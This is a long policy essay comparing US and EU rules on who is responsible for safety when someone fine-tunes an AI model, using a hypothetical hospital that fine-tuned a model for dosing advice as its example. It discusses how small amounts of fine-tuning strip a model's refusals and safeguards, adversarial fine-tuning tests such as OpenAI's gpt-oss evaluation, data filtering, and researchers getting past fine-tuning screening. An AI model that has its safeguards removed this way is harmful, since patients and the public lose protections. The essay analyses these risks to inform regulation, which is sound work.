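California's legislature tried a similar trigger in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of the resulting model. This compute threshold was 30% of the minimum for a covered model and did not rise with the size of the original.

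Below the threshold, the fine-tuned model counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused catastrophic harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. The bill therefore stated who was responsible for small modifications, whereas the European guidelines only imply it. Critics thought this unfair to developers of open-weight models, who would have been responsible for changes strangers made.

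Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections apply to the hospital network. Its original model took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the bill would not have applied at all. SB 53, the narrower law on frontier models that California passed in 2025, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

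### What a modification does to behaviour

A law could instead make modifiers responsible when a test shows that their model has become less safe. Such a rule would have applied to UltraMedical, the medical version of Llama that had become seriously unsafe, however much compute its makers used. But modifiers would learn whether they had new duties only after training and testing the model. The law would therefore have to require a test from everyone who fine-tunes a model in a covered setting, including those whose models had not become less safe.

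The regulator also needs to choose carefully how large a change counts. Results vary with the random seed, so a rule that applied after a rise of two percentage points would sometimes catch a modifier through bad luck, or let one avoid the rule by retraining until it got a lucky result. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the number of prompts beforehand and requiring modifiers to report every training run they tested. It should also keep some prompts secret so nobody can train on them.

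Removing safeguards is a narrower trigger, and EU law now contains an example. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the EU amendment, a provider whose system is not meant for this still breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer that bypasses the safeguards to make such material breaks the ban through its own use.

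This divides responsibility sensibly, but much depends on the word "significant", which the amendment does not define. If a few hundred training examples can remove a model's refusals, the modification has a large effect but is easy to make. If "significant" refers to effect, developers of open-weight models would bear little responsibility when other people fine-tune away the safeguards. If it refers to difficulty, developers may have to make the safeguards harder to remove or keep the dangerous ability out of the model altogether. The second reading fits the ban's purpose better, because safeguards that are so easy to remove are unreliable.

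A broader rule should also cover safeguards outside the weights. Schnurr lists changes to input and output filters, safety thresholds and human oversight among those that may alter a system's risk. Deliberately removing safeguards could make the modifier responsible without any measurement. Some modifiers make deliberate removal easy to prove by advertising their models as "uncensored". A regulator would have to rely on tests to identify accidental damage to safeguards. Neither approach would necessarily catch emergent misalignment.

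### Purpose, branding and Article 25

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, meaning complete AI systems for sensitive uses. Some are high-risk because the Act lists their uses, which include hiring, education and policing. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do.

The rule's text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, gives three ways for someone else to become the provider of a high-risk system, none of which depends on compute. They can put their own name or trademark on it, modify it substantially, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

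Rebranding is the easiest change to check. A company that sells another company's hiring software as its own becomes the provider even if it hasn't altered the software, although a contract may assign the duties differently. This gives customers and regulators someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show whether the software is safe.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first safety assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment. Schnurr uses the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants to show how hard this definition can be to apply. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer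 one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, and whether a change counts as substantial may depend on how broadly the vendor wrote the first assessment.

Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check for this, but admits that doing so would add to the burden. The FDA's 2024 rule similarly called for considering a laboratory's changes together.

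The hospital network's responsibility depends mostly on its system's purpose. The network turned a general-purpose model into a system that suggests diagnoses and doses, which is probably a medical device. If that device needs an outside assessment, the network is the provider of a high-risk system, even though its fine-tuning was 50,000 times below the threshold for models. It would have to manage risks, check its data and show that the system is accurate. But EU device law exempts some devices that health institutions make for their own use, so the network might argue that its system needs no outside assessment and is therefore not high-risk. This could bring the American laboratories' dispute to Europe.

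These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) includes AI embedded in medical devices in the second group. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing product laws protect people well enough that some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 25, can be limited. The network's position could therefore change again before the rules apply to it.

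Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. This resembles the FDA's treatment of existing tests, but EU lawmakers wrote the exemption into the law itself. The exemption gives hospitals a reason to finish fine-tuning before August 2028 and then leave the model unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

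Under the Act, when a modifier becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system but must help the new provider. The European Union spelled this out in the 2026 amendment. The help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and an original provider that refuses can be fined. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr finds, however, that the modifier has no direct duty to tell the original provider about the modification.

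A company can easily disguise a model's purpose by forbidding medical use in its terms of service and then advertising to doctors. The Commission proposes to disregard such disclaimers when a provider's examples or marketing promote the forbidden use, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It is harder to deal with a purpose that changes without anyone deciding to change it. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general AI assistant, which the personnel department begins using to compare job candidates. Hospital staff could just as easily begin asking an office assistant about doses. Treating every such employer as a provider would cover a huge number of organisations, but ignoring them would leave some high-risk uses with no provider.

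Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, defined a substantial modification by the risk it creates. Someone who deliberately changed a system became a developer if the change created any new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system. The act exempted changes that a system made by continuing to learn in use, if the first impact assessment had covered them. Unlike the one-third rule, this definition covers small changes with serious effects. But it applies only to discrimination, so a change that made a model omit a drug warning would not count, and a modifier who never tests the model could argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and continued to debate changes to it, so the definition is more useful as a model for other lawmakers than as a guide to current duties.

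### Agreeing on the changes beforehand

American device law offers an alternative to deciding after each change whether it was too large. Normally a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device has to apply to the FDA again. This works badly for AI software, whose makers may want to retrain it every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

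The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device describe the intended changes, explain how each will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. The second part covers the data, the retraining method, the performance the new version must reach and how users will receive it. A version that fails its tests stays off the market. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for retraining software that reads chest X-rays could not turn it into software that recommends drugs.

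These plans belong to the manufacturer that applied for authorisation. But an original AI developer could write a similar plan for other people's modifications. It would fine-tune the model on several sample datasets, find out how far a modifier can go before safety suffers, and publish the limits together with the tests. For the hospital network, the range might look like this:

| | Inside the range | Outside the range |
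|---|---|---|
| Training data | Up to 500 million tokens of clinical notes, screened for dangerous advice | Unscreened advice from the internet |
| Use | Drafts that a clinician reads and approves | Prescriptions sent without approval |
| Tools | Reading patient records and a drug database | Changing records or running code |
| Safeguards | The developer's filters and instructions stay in place | The hospital weakens or removes any of them |
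| Test results | No clear rise in missing warnings or lost refusals, on 770 prompts for each | A clear rise in either |

The hypothetical network trained on 200 million tokens, well inside the data limit. If it also stayed within the other limits and passed the tests, the developer's safety findings would still apply to the modified model. Otherwise, the network would have to either repair the model or make its own safety assessment and take over as provider. The tests would probably reveal the missing warning about kidney failure before any patient was hurt, provided that the prompts included patients with failing kidneys.

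The developer would need to test near the edges of the range, with several random seeds and with notes from more than one hospital. Fine-tuning on a particular hospital's records could still damage the model in ways that the sample notes did not, so the modifier still has to run the tests. With a paid fine-tuning service, the developer could run the tests itself and withhold the altered model until it passed. With open weights, it could only publish the range and the tests, and perhaps make them a condition of the licence. People who want a model without safeguards would ignore these measures, so the law would still need to make deliberate removal of safeguards a trigger for shifting responsibility.

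A change inside the range can also cause problems in connected systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system rates the risk of surgery and passes its ratings to others, including one that sets the alarms on the ward. The first vendor updates its system under a plan agreed in advance, and the ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's makers had tested it with the old ratings, and it may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. A plan should therefore require the modifier to warn whoever runs the connected systems and to test the systems together.

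The hardest part may be persuading developers to offer a useful range of modifications. Schnurr notes that under the AI Act, how much a provider covers in its first assessment helps determine who must pay for reassessment later. A cautious developer could permit almost nothing, leaving modifiers responsible for almost every change. A legislature could respond by requiring any developer that promotes its model for fine-tuning to offer a tested range. The Commission's draft guidelines similarly consider what a provider promotes as well as what it forbids. A developer that advertised its model to hospitals would then have to test it on hospital data and could not simply exclude medical fine-tuning in its terms of service.

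## What the original developer should answer for

Even if an original developer carefully tests a range of modifications, other people will alter its model in ways it did not test. Williams and colleagues compared three ways a government could deal with the resulting risk: regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. They recommend issuing guidance now and including rules about modification in any regulation of original developers. They would add duties for some modifiers only if those measures proved insufficient.

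Regulating modifiers would let an agency act against the person who made a model dangerous. Even if modifiers only had to register, the government would know who they are. But the law would then cover many thousands of organisations, whereas the FDA's 2024 rule would have covered only about 1,200 laboratories. Williams and colleagues expect that some small organisations would leave the market and others would ignore the rules because they doubted anyone would enforce them.

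Original developers are easier to regulate because there are few of them, and some already take some of the needed precautions. Williams and colleagues reported that, in early 2025, many developers said they monitored customers' activity and prohibited attempts to get around safety features. Google DeepMind's safety framework left a margin for later improvements to a model, and Anthropic's provided for experiments with modifications. A legal duty would hold the other developers to a similar standard.

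The main weakness of giving an agency power only over original developers is that it could do nothing to a reckless modifier. A developer might set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company is not allowed to use, unless the law held whoever controlled both companies responsible. Developers who have to answer for other people's changes may also forbid fine-tuning, or monitor their customers so closely that privacy suffers.

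Williams and colleagues would regulate modifiers directly if modified models caused enough harm despite the other measures. Even then, the duties would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model and who either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have some other reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in dangerous abilities, and heavy use of compute. They suggest that the compute threshold could start at 10 per cent of the one at which the original model comes under regulation. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

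Ten per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^24 FLOP, about 8,000 times what the hospital network used. The network also did not knowingly alter any safeguards, so it would probably have no duties under this scheme unless the developer had warned it that medical fine-tuning could remove warnings about dangerous doses. The developer's warnings would therefore affect who else was responsible, which is a good reason to make them compulsory.

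Regulating original developers first seems sensible, but waiting for evidence of harm before regulating anyone else is risky. Verified cases of harm are scarce, and an agency could wait a long time for them if it doesn't require anyone to record modifications. By then, hospitals may depend on the models the agency wants to change, as the FDA found with laboratory-developed tests.

### Can a developer foresee what modifiers will do?

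Developers can object that nobody can foresee everything other people will do with a model. Williams and colleagues accept this, and it is plainly true of particular cases. The developer in the worked example had never seen the network's discharge letters and could not have known what the model would learn from them.

A developer can foresee some kinds of modification, and test for the likely damage, even without knowing who its customers will be. Since Qi and colleagues published their experiments in 2023, developers have had reason to expect that fine-tuning on harmless data will weaken refusals. A company that promotes its model to hospitals can also expect them to train it on medical records.

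Companies that made gonorrhoea test kits for urine could likewise guess that laboratories would use them on throat swabs, yet the FDA regarded the laboratory as the manufacturer of the altered test. That was tolerable partly because the laboratory had to check the kit first and had only one thing to check. A hospital that fine-tunes a frontier model may have no duty to check it, and would probably need help with much of the testing. So there is a case for asking more of an AI developer than the FDA asked of a kit's maker.

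The objection is stronger when it concerns control. The developer of an open-weight model can foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals, but cannot stop them after release. But the developer decides whether to release the weights, so it is reasonable to require it to show beforehand that the model would be acceptably safe even without its refusals. A fair rule would make developers answer for modifications that are common, cheap or advertised by the developer. They should not answer for a harmful dataset they could not have known about, or a tool that someone invents years later, unless they learn of the danger and keep quiet.

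### What each duty can achieve

The way a developer releases its model determines how much it can do about each of the duties that a law might impose.

| Duty | Paid fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release, and again on each altered model | Only before release |
| Documentation | Can go privately to each customer | Usually public, so attackers can read it too |
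| Screening and monitoring | Possible for customers, training data and later use | Almost impossible after download |
| Licence terms | The developer can cut off anyone who breaks them | The developer has to find the modifier and sue |
| Notice of updates | Reaches every customer | Reaches only those who look for it |
| Incident reports | The developer can compare them with its own records | The developer depends on what modifiers send |

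Testing should include altering the model in the ways a modifier might. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Fine-tuning a model this way is a much better test than checking whether the original refuses, but it depends on how well the testers try to make the model dangerous, and these testers worked for the company that wanted to release it.

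Since later modifiers may have better methods, Williams and colleagues would also require a safety margin, which they call a buffer. If a developer would not release a model that scored 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and its own fine-tuning experiments raise scores by up to 15 points, it should withhold any model that scores above 45 before fine-tuning. The margin protects against improvements about as large as those the developer has seen, but a new technique could raise scores by more.

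Documentation mainly helps honest modifiers. The hospital network needs to know which dangers the developer tested for, how the model scored, and which safeguards are in the weights and which in separate filters. It also needs the tests themselves, or instructions for similar ones, so it can repeat them after fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues include this in their proposed guidance. The developer should still keep some test questions secret.

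With a paid service, the developer can screen customers as well as their training data. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require a developer to prevent fine-tuning above 10 per cent of the original training compute, or to make extra checks before allowing it. That would not help with the hospital network, whose fine-tuning used far less compute. Testing every altered model before the customer can use it would be more useful, because even a small amount of fine-tuning can do damage. Developers would also need a shared register to turn away customers who had misused another company's model, and someone would have to set it up and keep it accurate.

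Screening can't catch everything. Researchers got past OpenAI's checks on GPT-4, for example. More thorough monitoring might require the developer to store customers' conversations for long periods, and a hospital would have good reason to object. The developer could reduce the problem by running its safety tests on the altered model and keeping only the results, not the patient records or the clinicians' questions.

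Licence terms can state which modifications the developer has tested and which it forbids. They are useful against established companies, which have reputations and money to lose, but not against anonymous people who mean harm. They can also make modified models easier to trace. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, requires anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version to begin its name with "Llama". OpenAI released gpt-oss under a standard open-source licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model with few conditions.

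Developers should tell modifiers before changing a model or its filters, because a tuned model that passed its tests with the old filter may fail with the new one. They should also announce faults they discover after release. If the developer learns that fine-tuning on clinical notes tends to remove drug warnings, it should tell the network, even if the network downloaded the model a year earlier. Williams and colleagues also recommend clear version records, so that a modifier or investigator can trace a modified model to its original.

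Incident reports let the developer find patterns that no single modifier can see. A missing warning at one hospital looks like an ordinary clinical mistake, but if ten hospitals report the same omission, that points to the model they all fine-tuned. Reports of serious incidents should also go to a regulator, since a developer that fears lawsuits may be slow to publicise them. But hospitals can report only what they notice, and a clinician who approves a dangerous dose may never suspect that fine-tuning contributed to it.

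### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried to build protection into open weights. Fine-tuning can undo most attempts to strengthen a finished model's refusals through further training. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data is more promising, because users can then extract less of it once the refusals are gone.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological weapons. They then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on as many as 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods applied after the original training. They did no worse on unrelated subjects, and the filtering added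 less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

The models were far smaller than frontier models, and the larger models might work out some of what the filter had removed. The researchers also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. A modifier could therefore undo much of the protection without changing the weights. Filtering would be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers to find and repair faults.

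Filtering the original training data removes knowledge, so it cannot protect a useful behaviour. The hospital's model needs information about which drugs are dangerous for patients with failing kidneys. Fine-tuning removed its tendency to include that information in its answers, and no filter would have preserved that tendency. Filtering is better suited to rare, specialised knowledge that most legitimate modifiers do not need.

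Williams and colleagues suggest that the law might exempt people who alter a model's safeguards if its developer could show that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without them. A small clinic would then have less to prove, and the developer would have a reason to invest in filtering. The exemption would have to cover only the dangers the developer had tested for, because a model with no knowledge of biological weapons can still give lethal medical advice.

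### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission, the documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, training and testing data, and the tools needed to integrate it. The developer must supply this without being asked and keep it up to date. The list does not include safety test results, though the general duty to explain a model's limitations might cover some of them.

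The hospital network would be entitled to this documentation because it is building an AI system. Someone who only fine-tunes a model and posts the new weights online might not be. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duty if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The network's original model is one of these, so its developer would normally have to provide the documentation. The smaller open models that most people can afford to modify might come without it. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

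Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets the safety duties for models with systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies these duties to modification. Developers that sign the Code commit to safeguards robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. They also commit to telling modifiers how to report serious incidents. A developer that does not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show by other adequate means that it complies.

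EU law therefore treats modification mainly as a risk of the original model. The developer must prepare for fine-tuning but need not examine each altered version. A modifier normally becomes responsible for the new model only above the one-third compute threshold. Article 55 also covers only large-scale dangers, so it would not require the developer to prevent one hospital's model from omitting a drug warning.

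California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, describes SB 53 as focusing more on transparency and risk management than the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack includes later fine-tuning in that total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training a model in stages.

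The same text defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. This seems to exclude an organisation that uses a little computing power to fine-tune someone else's very large model. So SB 53 covers versions that the original developer substantially modifies, but not most versions that its customers make. It also would not apply to the hospital network's original model, which is below the threshold.

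New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Text published by the New York State Senate defines frontier models and developers in almost the same words as California's law, so it has the same gap. The Act counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if someone dies or is injured as a result. This would cover an intruder tampering with a closed model, but rarely someone modifying an open-weight model, because the licence usually permits modification.

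Congress has not passed a comparable law. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) described American AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November. The most relevant proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would also apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to committee the same day.

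The FRONTIER Act addresses modification more directly than the state laws. Its examples of a "substantial modification" include releasing a model's weights and "enabling a new fine-tuning capability", if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. This is a good time to require a report, because the developer can still decide not to let other people change the model. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most harm from a badly tuned medical model would fall well below those thresholds.

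The bill is less clear than California's law about who counts as a frontier developer. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but doesn't specify that the entity itself must have used that much. A hospital that fine-tuned a model of this size probably would not qualify, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, names the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets. States could still regulate how deployers use AI, so a state could set rules for a hospital's use of its altered model. The state's power to require the hospital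 to report on the fine-tuning might depend on whether fine-tuning made the hospital an "AI developer".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of frontier development. He had already called for compulsory testing in June. He wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

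These five elements are aimed at the companies that build frontier models. They would protect users of modified versions mainly if the required assessments and tests covered fine-tuning, so a legislature should state explicitly that they must. Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. That is largely true of closed models like Anthropic's. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the potential for misuse also depends on what modifiers do.

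Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas. Amodei would also keep existing liability rules, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". A state could then impose duties on modifiers that the federal law left out, and a court could hold a careless modifier partly responsible, though only after someone had been hurt.

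## What the organisation that modifies a model should answer for

A court can find an organisation careless in modifying a model only by comparing its conduct with that of a careful organisation, and there is little AI law on what a careful one would do. American laboratories have had a written standard since April 2003, in the CLIA regulations (42 CFR 493.1253). Its requirements are stricter for a laboratory that changes another company's test than for one that uses the test as sold.

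### Verify or establish

A laboratory that starts using an FDA-authorised test without changing it must verify the test before reporting any patient's result. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can report, and check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.

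A laboratory that modifies an authorised test, or builds its own, has to establish the test's performance itself rather than rely on the manufacturer's figures, and it must cover more characteristics than a laboratory that uses an authorised test unmodified. For example, a laboratory that ran a gonorrhoea kit on urine, as the FDA had cleared it, could do a fairly short comparison. If it switched to throat swabs, it also had to find out the smallest amount of the bacterium the kit could detect and whether other substances in the sample interfered.

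The list translates fairly well to a fine-tuned model, as it would apply to the hospital network:

| What a laboratory must establish | Meaning for a test | Rough equivalent for the network's model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results are close to the true value | Drafts match what specialists would advise on past cases |
| Precision | Repeating the test gives the same result | The same notes produce the same warning every time |
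| Analytical sensitivity | The smallest amount the test can detect | How slight the signs of kidney failure can be before the model misses them |
| Analytical specificity | Other substances do not distort the result | Out-of-date results or irrelevant details in the notes do not change the advice |
| Reportable range | The values over which the test is reliable | The kinds of patient and record on which the network tested the model |
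| Reference intervals | The normal values for the laboratory's patients | How often each warning should appear among the network's patients |

The regulation ends its list with "any other performance characteristic required for test performance". For a model, that would have to include things laboratories don't need to measure, such as whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

The duty to establish performance applies to any modification, however small. A laboratory can't argue, as the hospital network could under the European guidelines, that it changed only a tiny fraction of the original. This rule suits AI because even a little fine-tuning can do a lot of damage. The burden is tolerable because the laboratory has to measure its test's performance and keep the records, but doesn't need permission to use the test.

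A less obvious part of the rule, which may be just as useful, requires a laboratory to establish a test's performance if the manufacturer supplies no figures, even if the laboratory changes nothing. For AI, this would mean that a hospital could rely on a developer's results only where the developer had published some. If the developer had never measured how often its model omits drug warnings, every hospital that used the model would have to measure this itself, and hospitals would have a good reason to prefer a developer that had already done the work.

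The rule sets no minimum accuracy for a test. Each laboratory sets its own standard, so one with low standards can measure a mediocre test correctly and go on using it. An AI regulator could copy the rule but set pass marks on tests for a few failures likely to kill people, such as omitting a dose warning, and let the modifier set the rest.

### The director and the daily checks

CLIA makes one named person responsible for all this. Under eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, the director of a laboratory that runs complex tests must ensure that its methods are good enough for patient care and that it reports results only when the system is working properly. Directors can delegate the work but remain responsible for it. They must visit at least once every six months and may direct no more than five laboratories. They must also approve, sign and date every change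 to a procedure before staff use it.

For an AI modifier, the equivalent would be a person with enough training to understand the test results and enough authority to stop a release. Many organisations already have someone with responsibility for AI in their job title. But no general US law on fine-tuning imposes personal duties like these, and in the worked example nobody at the hospital network had to sign anything before clinicians began using the model. The limit of five laboratories is also worth copying in some form, since a consultant who signed for hundreds of modified models could not have examined many of them.

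Laboratories also check their tests continually. Each day they run a yes-or-no test on patients, they must normally also run one sample that should be positive and one that should be negative. At least every six months, and after a complete change of chemicals or the replacement of a critical part, they must confirm that their tests are still accurate across their range. The databases, filters and record formats around a model change too, even though its weights do not deteriorate as chemicals do. The network could keep a small set of cases, some that need a warning and some that don't, and run the model on them every morning and after every update.

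### Tests that come from outside

A laboratory may miss errors in tests it designs and checks itself, so CLIA also requires proficiency testing. CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) explains that an approved outside programme sends samples to the laboratory, usually three times a year, and grades the results. Staff must treat these samples exactly as they treat patients' samples, so they may not run them more often than usual or give them to the best technician. A laboratory that sends them to another laboratory can lose its certificate, and its director can lose the right to direct any laboratory for two years.

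Each round usually has only five samples per test. In fields such as toxicology a laboratory passes with 80 per cent, although for blood grouping it needs 100 per cent. At the 80 per cent threshold, a laboratory that gets one result in five wrong on average would still pass about 74 per cent of the time (0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2). CMS deals with this partly by looking at several rounds. A laboratory that fails two in a row, or two out of three, may have to stop offering the test.

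A programme for modified models could send hundreds of questions instead of five samples, because questions are easier to copy and send than blood. It would have to keep them secret and replace them often, so public benchmarks would be a poor substitute. Under CLIA, a non-profit organisation or government body must run each programme, and at least ten laboratories must take part for each test. It would probably be easy to find ten hospitals that had fine-tuned the same open-weight model, and comparing their models would help show whether a fault came from the original or from one hospital's data.

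CMS requires proficiency testing only for a limited list of common tests. For other tests, the laboratory must check its accuracy at least twice a year, for instance by splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory and comparing results. Hospitals could do something similar without waiting for a national programme, by exchanging past cases with the patients' details removed.

One unusual programme tests people as well as laboratories. Everyone who examines Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer must take a test on a set of ten slides at least once a year. According to eCFR, anyone who scores below 90 per cent must take it again, and after a third failure must stop examining slides until they have had at least 35 hours of training and passed another test. This would be a good precedent for testing the clinicians who approve AI drafts. The network relies on them to catch its model's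 mistakes, and in the worked example one of them missed one. The network could find out how often clinicians miss mistakes by placing a few drafts with known errors among the real ones, as long as it removed those drafts before they could affect a patient.

### Inspection and the loss of a certificate

Inspectors visit a laboratory before CMS gives it a certificate of compliance, and usually every two years after that. eCFR's *Subpart Q—Inspection* lets them interview staff, copy records, watch people work and ask the laboratory to test samples in front of them. They can also visit in response to a complaint. Laboratories that run only the simplest tests do not have routine inspections. A laboratory can also choose accreditation by a private body, and CMS makes its own visits to check.

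An inspector of a modified model could ask for the test plan, the results for every version and the reason for each release, and then test the model on new questions. Inspectors would need to understand both medicine and AI, and few people do. It would make sense to follow CLIA and inspect only the riskier uses, which would include a hospital's dosing advice but not its newsletter.

CMS can suspend, limit or revoke a laboratory's certificate. It can fine a laboratory up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for a fault that puts patients in immediate jeopardy. It can also write to the laboratory's clients to tell them what is wrong. Suspending or revoking the certificate also ends the laboratory's payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and many laboratories could not survive without those payments.

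Organisations that modify AI models, unlike clinical laboratories, have no certificate to lose. A general licence for everyone who fine-tunes a model would be very hard to enforce because anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it. Hospitals are an easier case because most of them, like laboratories, depend on Medicare. Congress could make part of their Medicare funding conditional on keeping test records for any model they modify. This would not cover careless banks or malicious individuals, but it would use an existing inspection system and a penalty that hospitals take seriously.

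### Europe's exemption for in-house tests

Article 5(5) of the European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) exempts tests that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the rules for commercial tests, though they must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. To qualify, the institution must work under a suitable quality system, publish a declaration about its tests, review its experience of using them and correct faults. It may not make them on an industrial scale or transfer them to another legal entity.

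The regulation also requires the institution to explain why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. Laboratories do not have to comply with this until the end of 2030, and they may never have to. The *EFLM Position Statement* (Cobbaert, Neumaier and colleagues, 2026), from a European federation of laboratory specialists, reports that the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 to revise the article. It lists dropping this justification among the improvements, along with recognising the quality systems that laboratories already have. The federation's members would have had to do the paperwork, so its approval is not surprising.

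A similar condition for AI would require a hospital to show why neither an unmodified model nor a commercial medical one was good enough. That might prevent some pointless modifications, but new models appear every few months, so the hospital would have to keep rewriting its justification. It seems more useful to require evidence that the modified model works.

The Commission's proposal on transfer is more relevant. LabMed's comparison of the texts shows that a health institution could give its test to another if public health or patients' safety justified it. Both would have to keep the test traceable, and the recipient would have to report any incident to the institution that made the test. These are sensible conditions for a hospital that shares fine-tuned weights with a neighbouring hospital. Under the American rule, the recipient would also have to check the model on its own patients.

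The proposal is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of it. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* reports that the member states' health ministers have agreed a common position on the wider reform of device law. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

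The hospital network's model does not examine specimens, so it would come under the EU's separate regulation on medical devices, which has a similar exemption for devices made in-house. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, points out that under a literal reading of that exemption, patients may not use an in-house device outside the hospital, even a splint moulded for them there. It has asked for an amendment. The restriction could matter if the network gave patients a version of its model to use at home.

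### What AI and health laws require

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, monitor its operation and report serious incidents. Deployers who control the input data must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties begin on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules, which for medical devices means August 2028.

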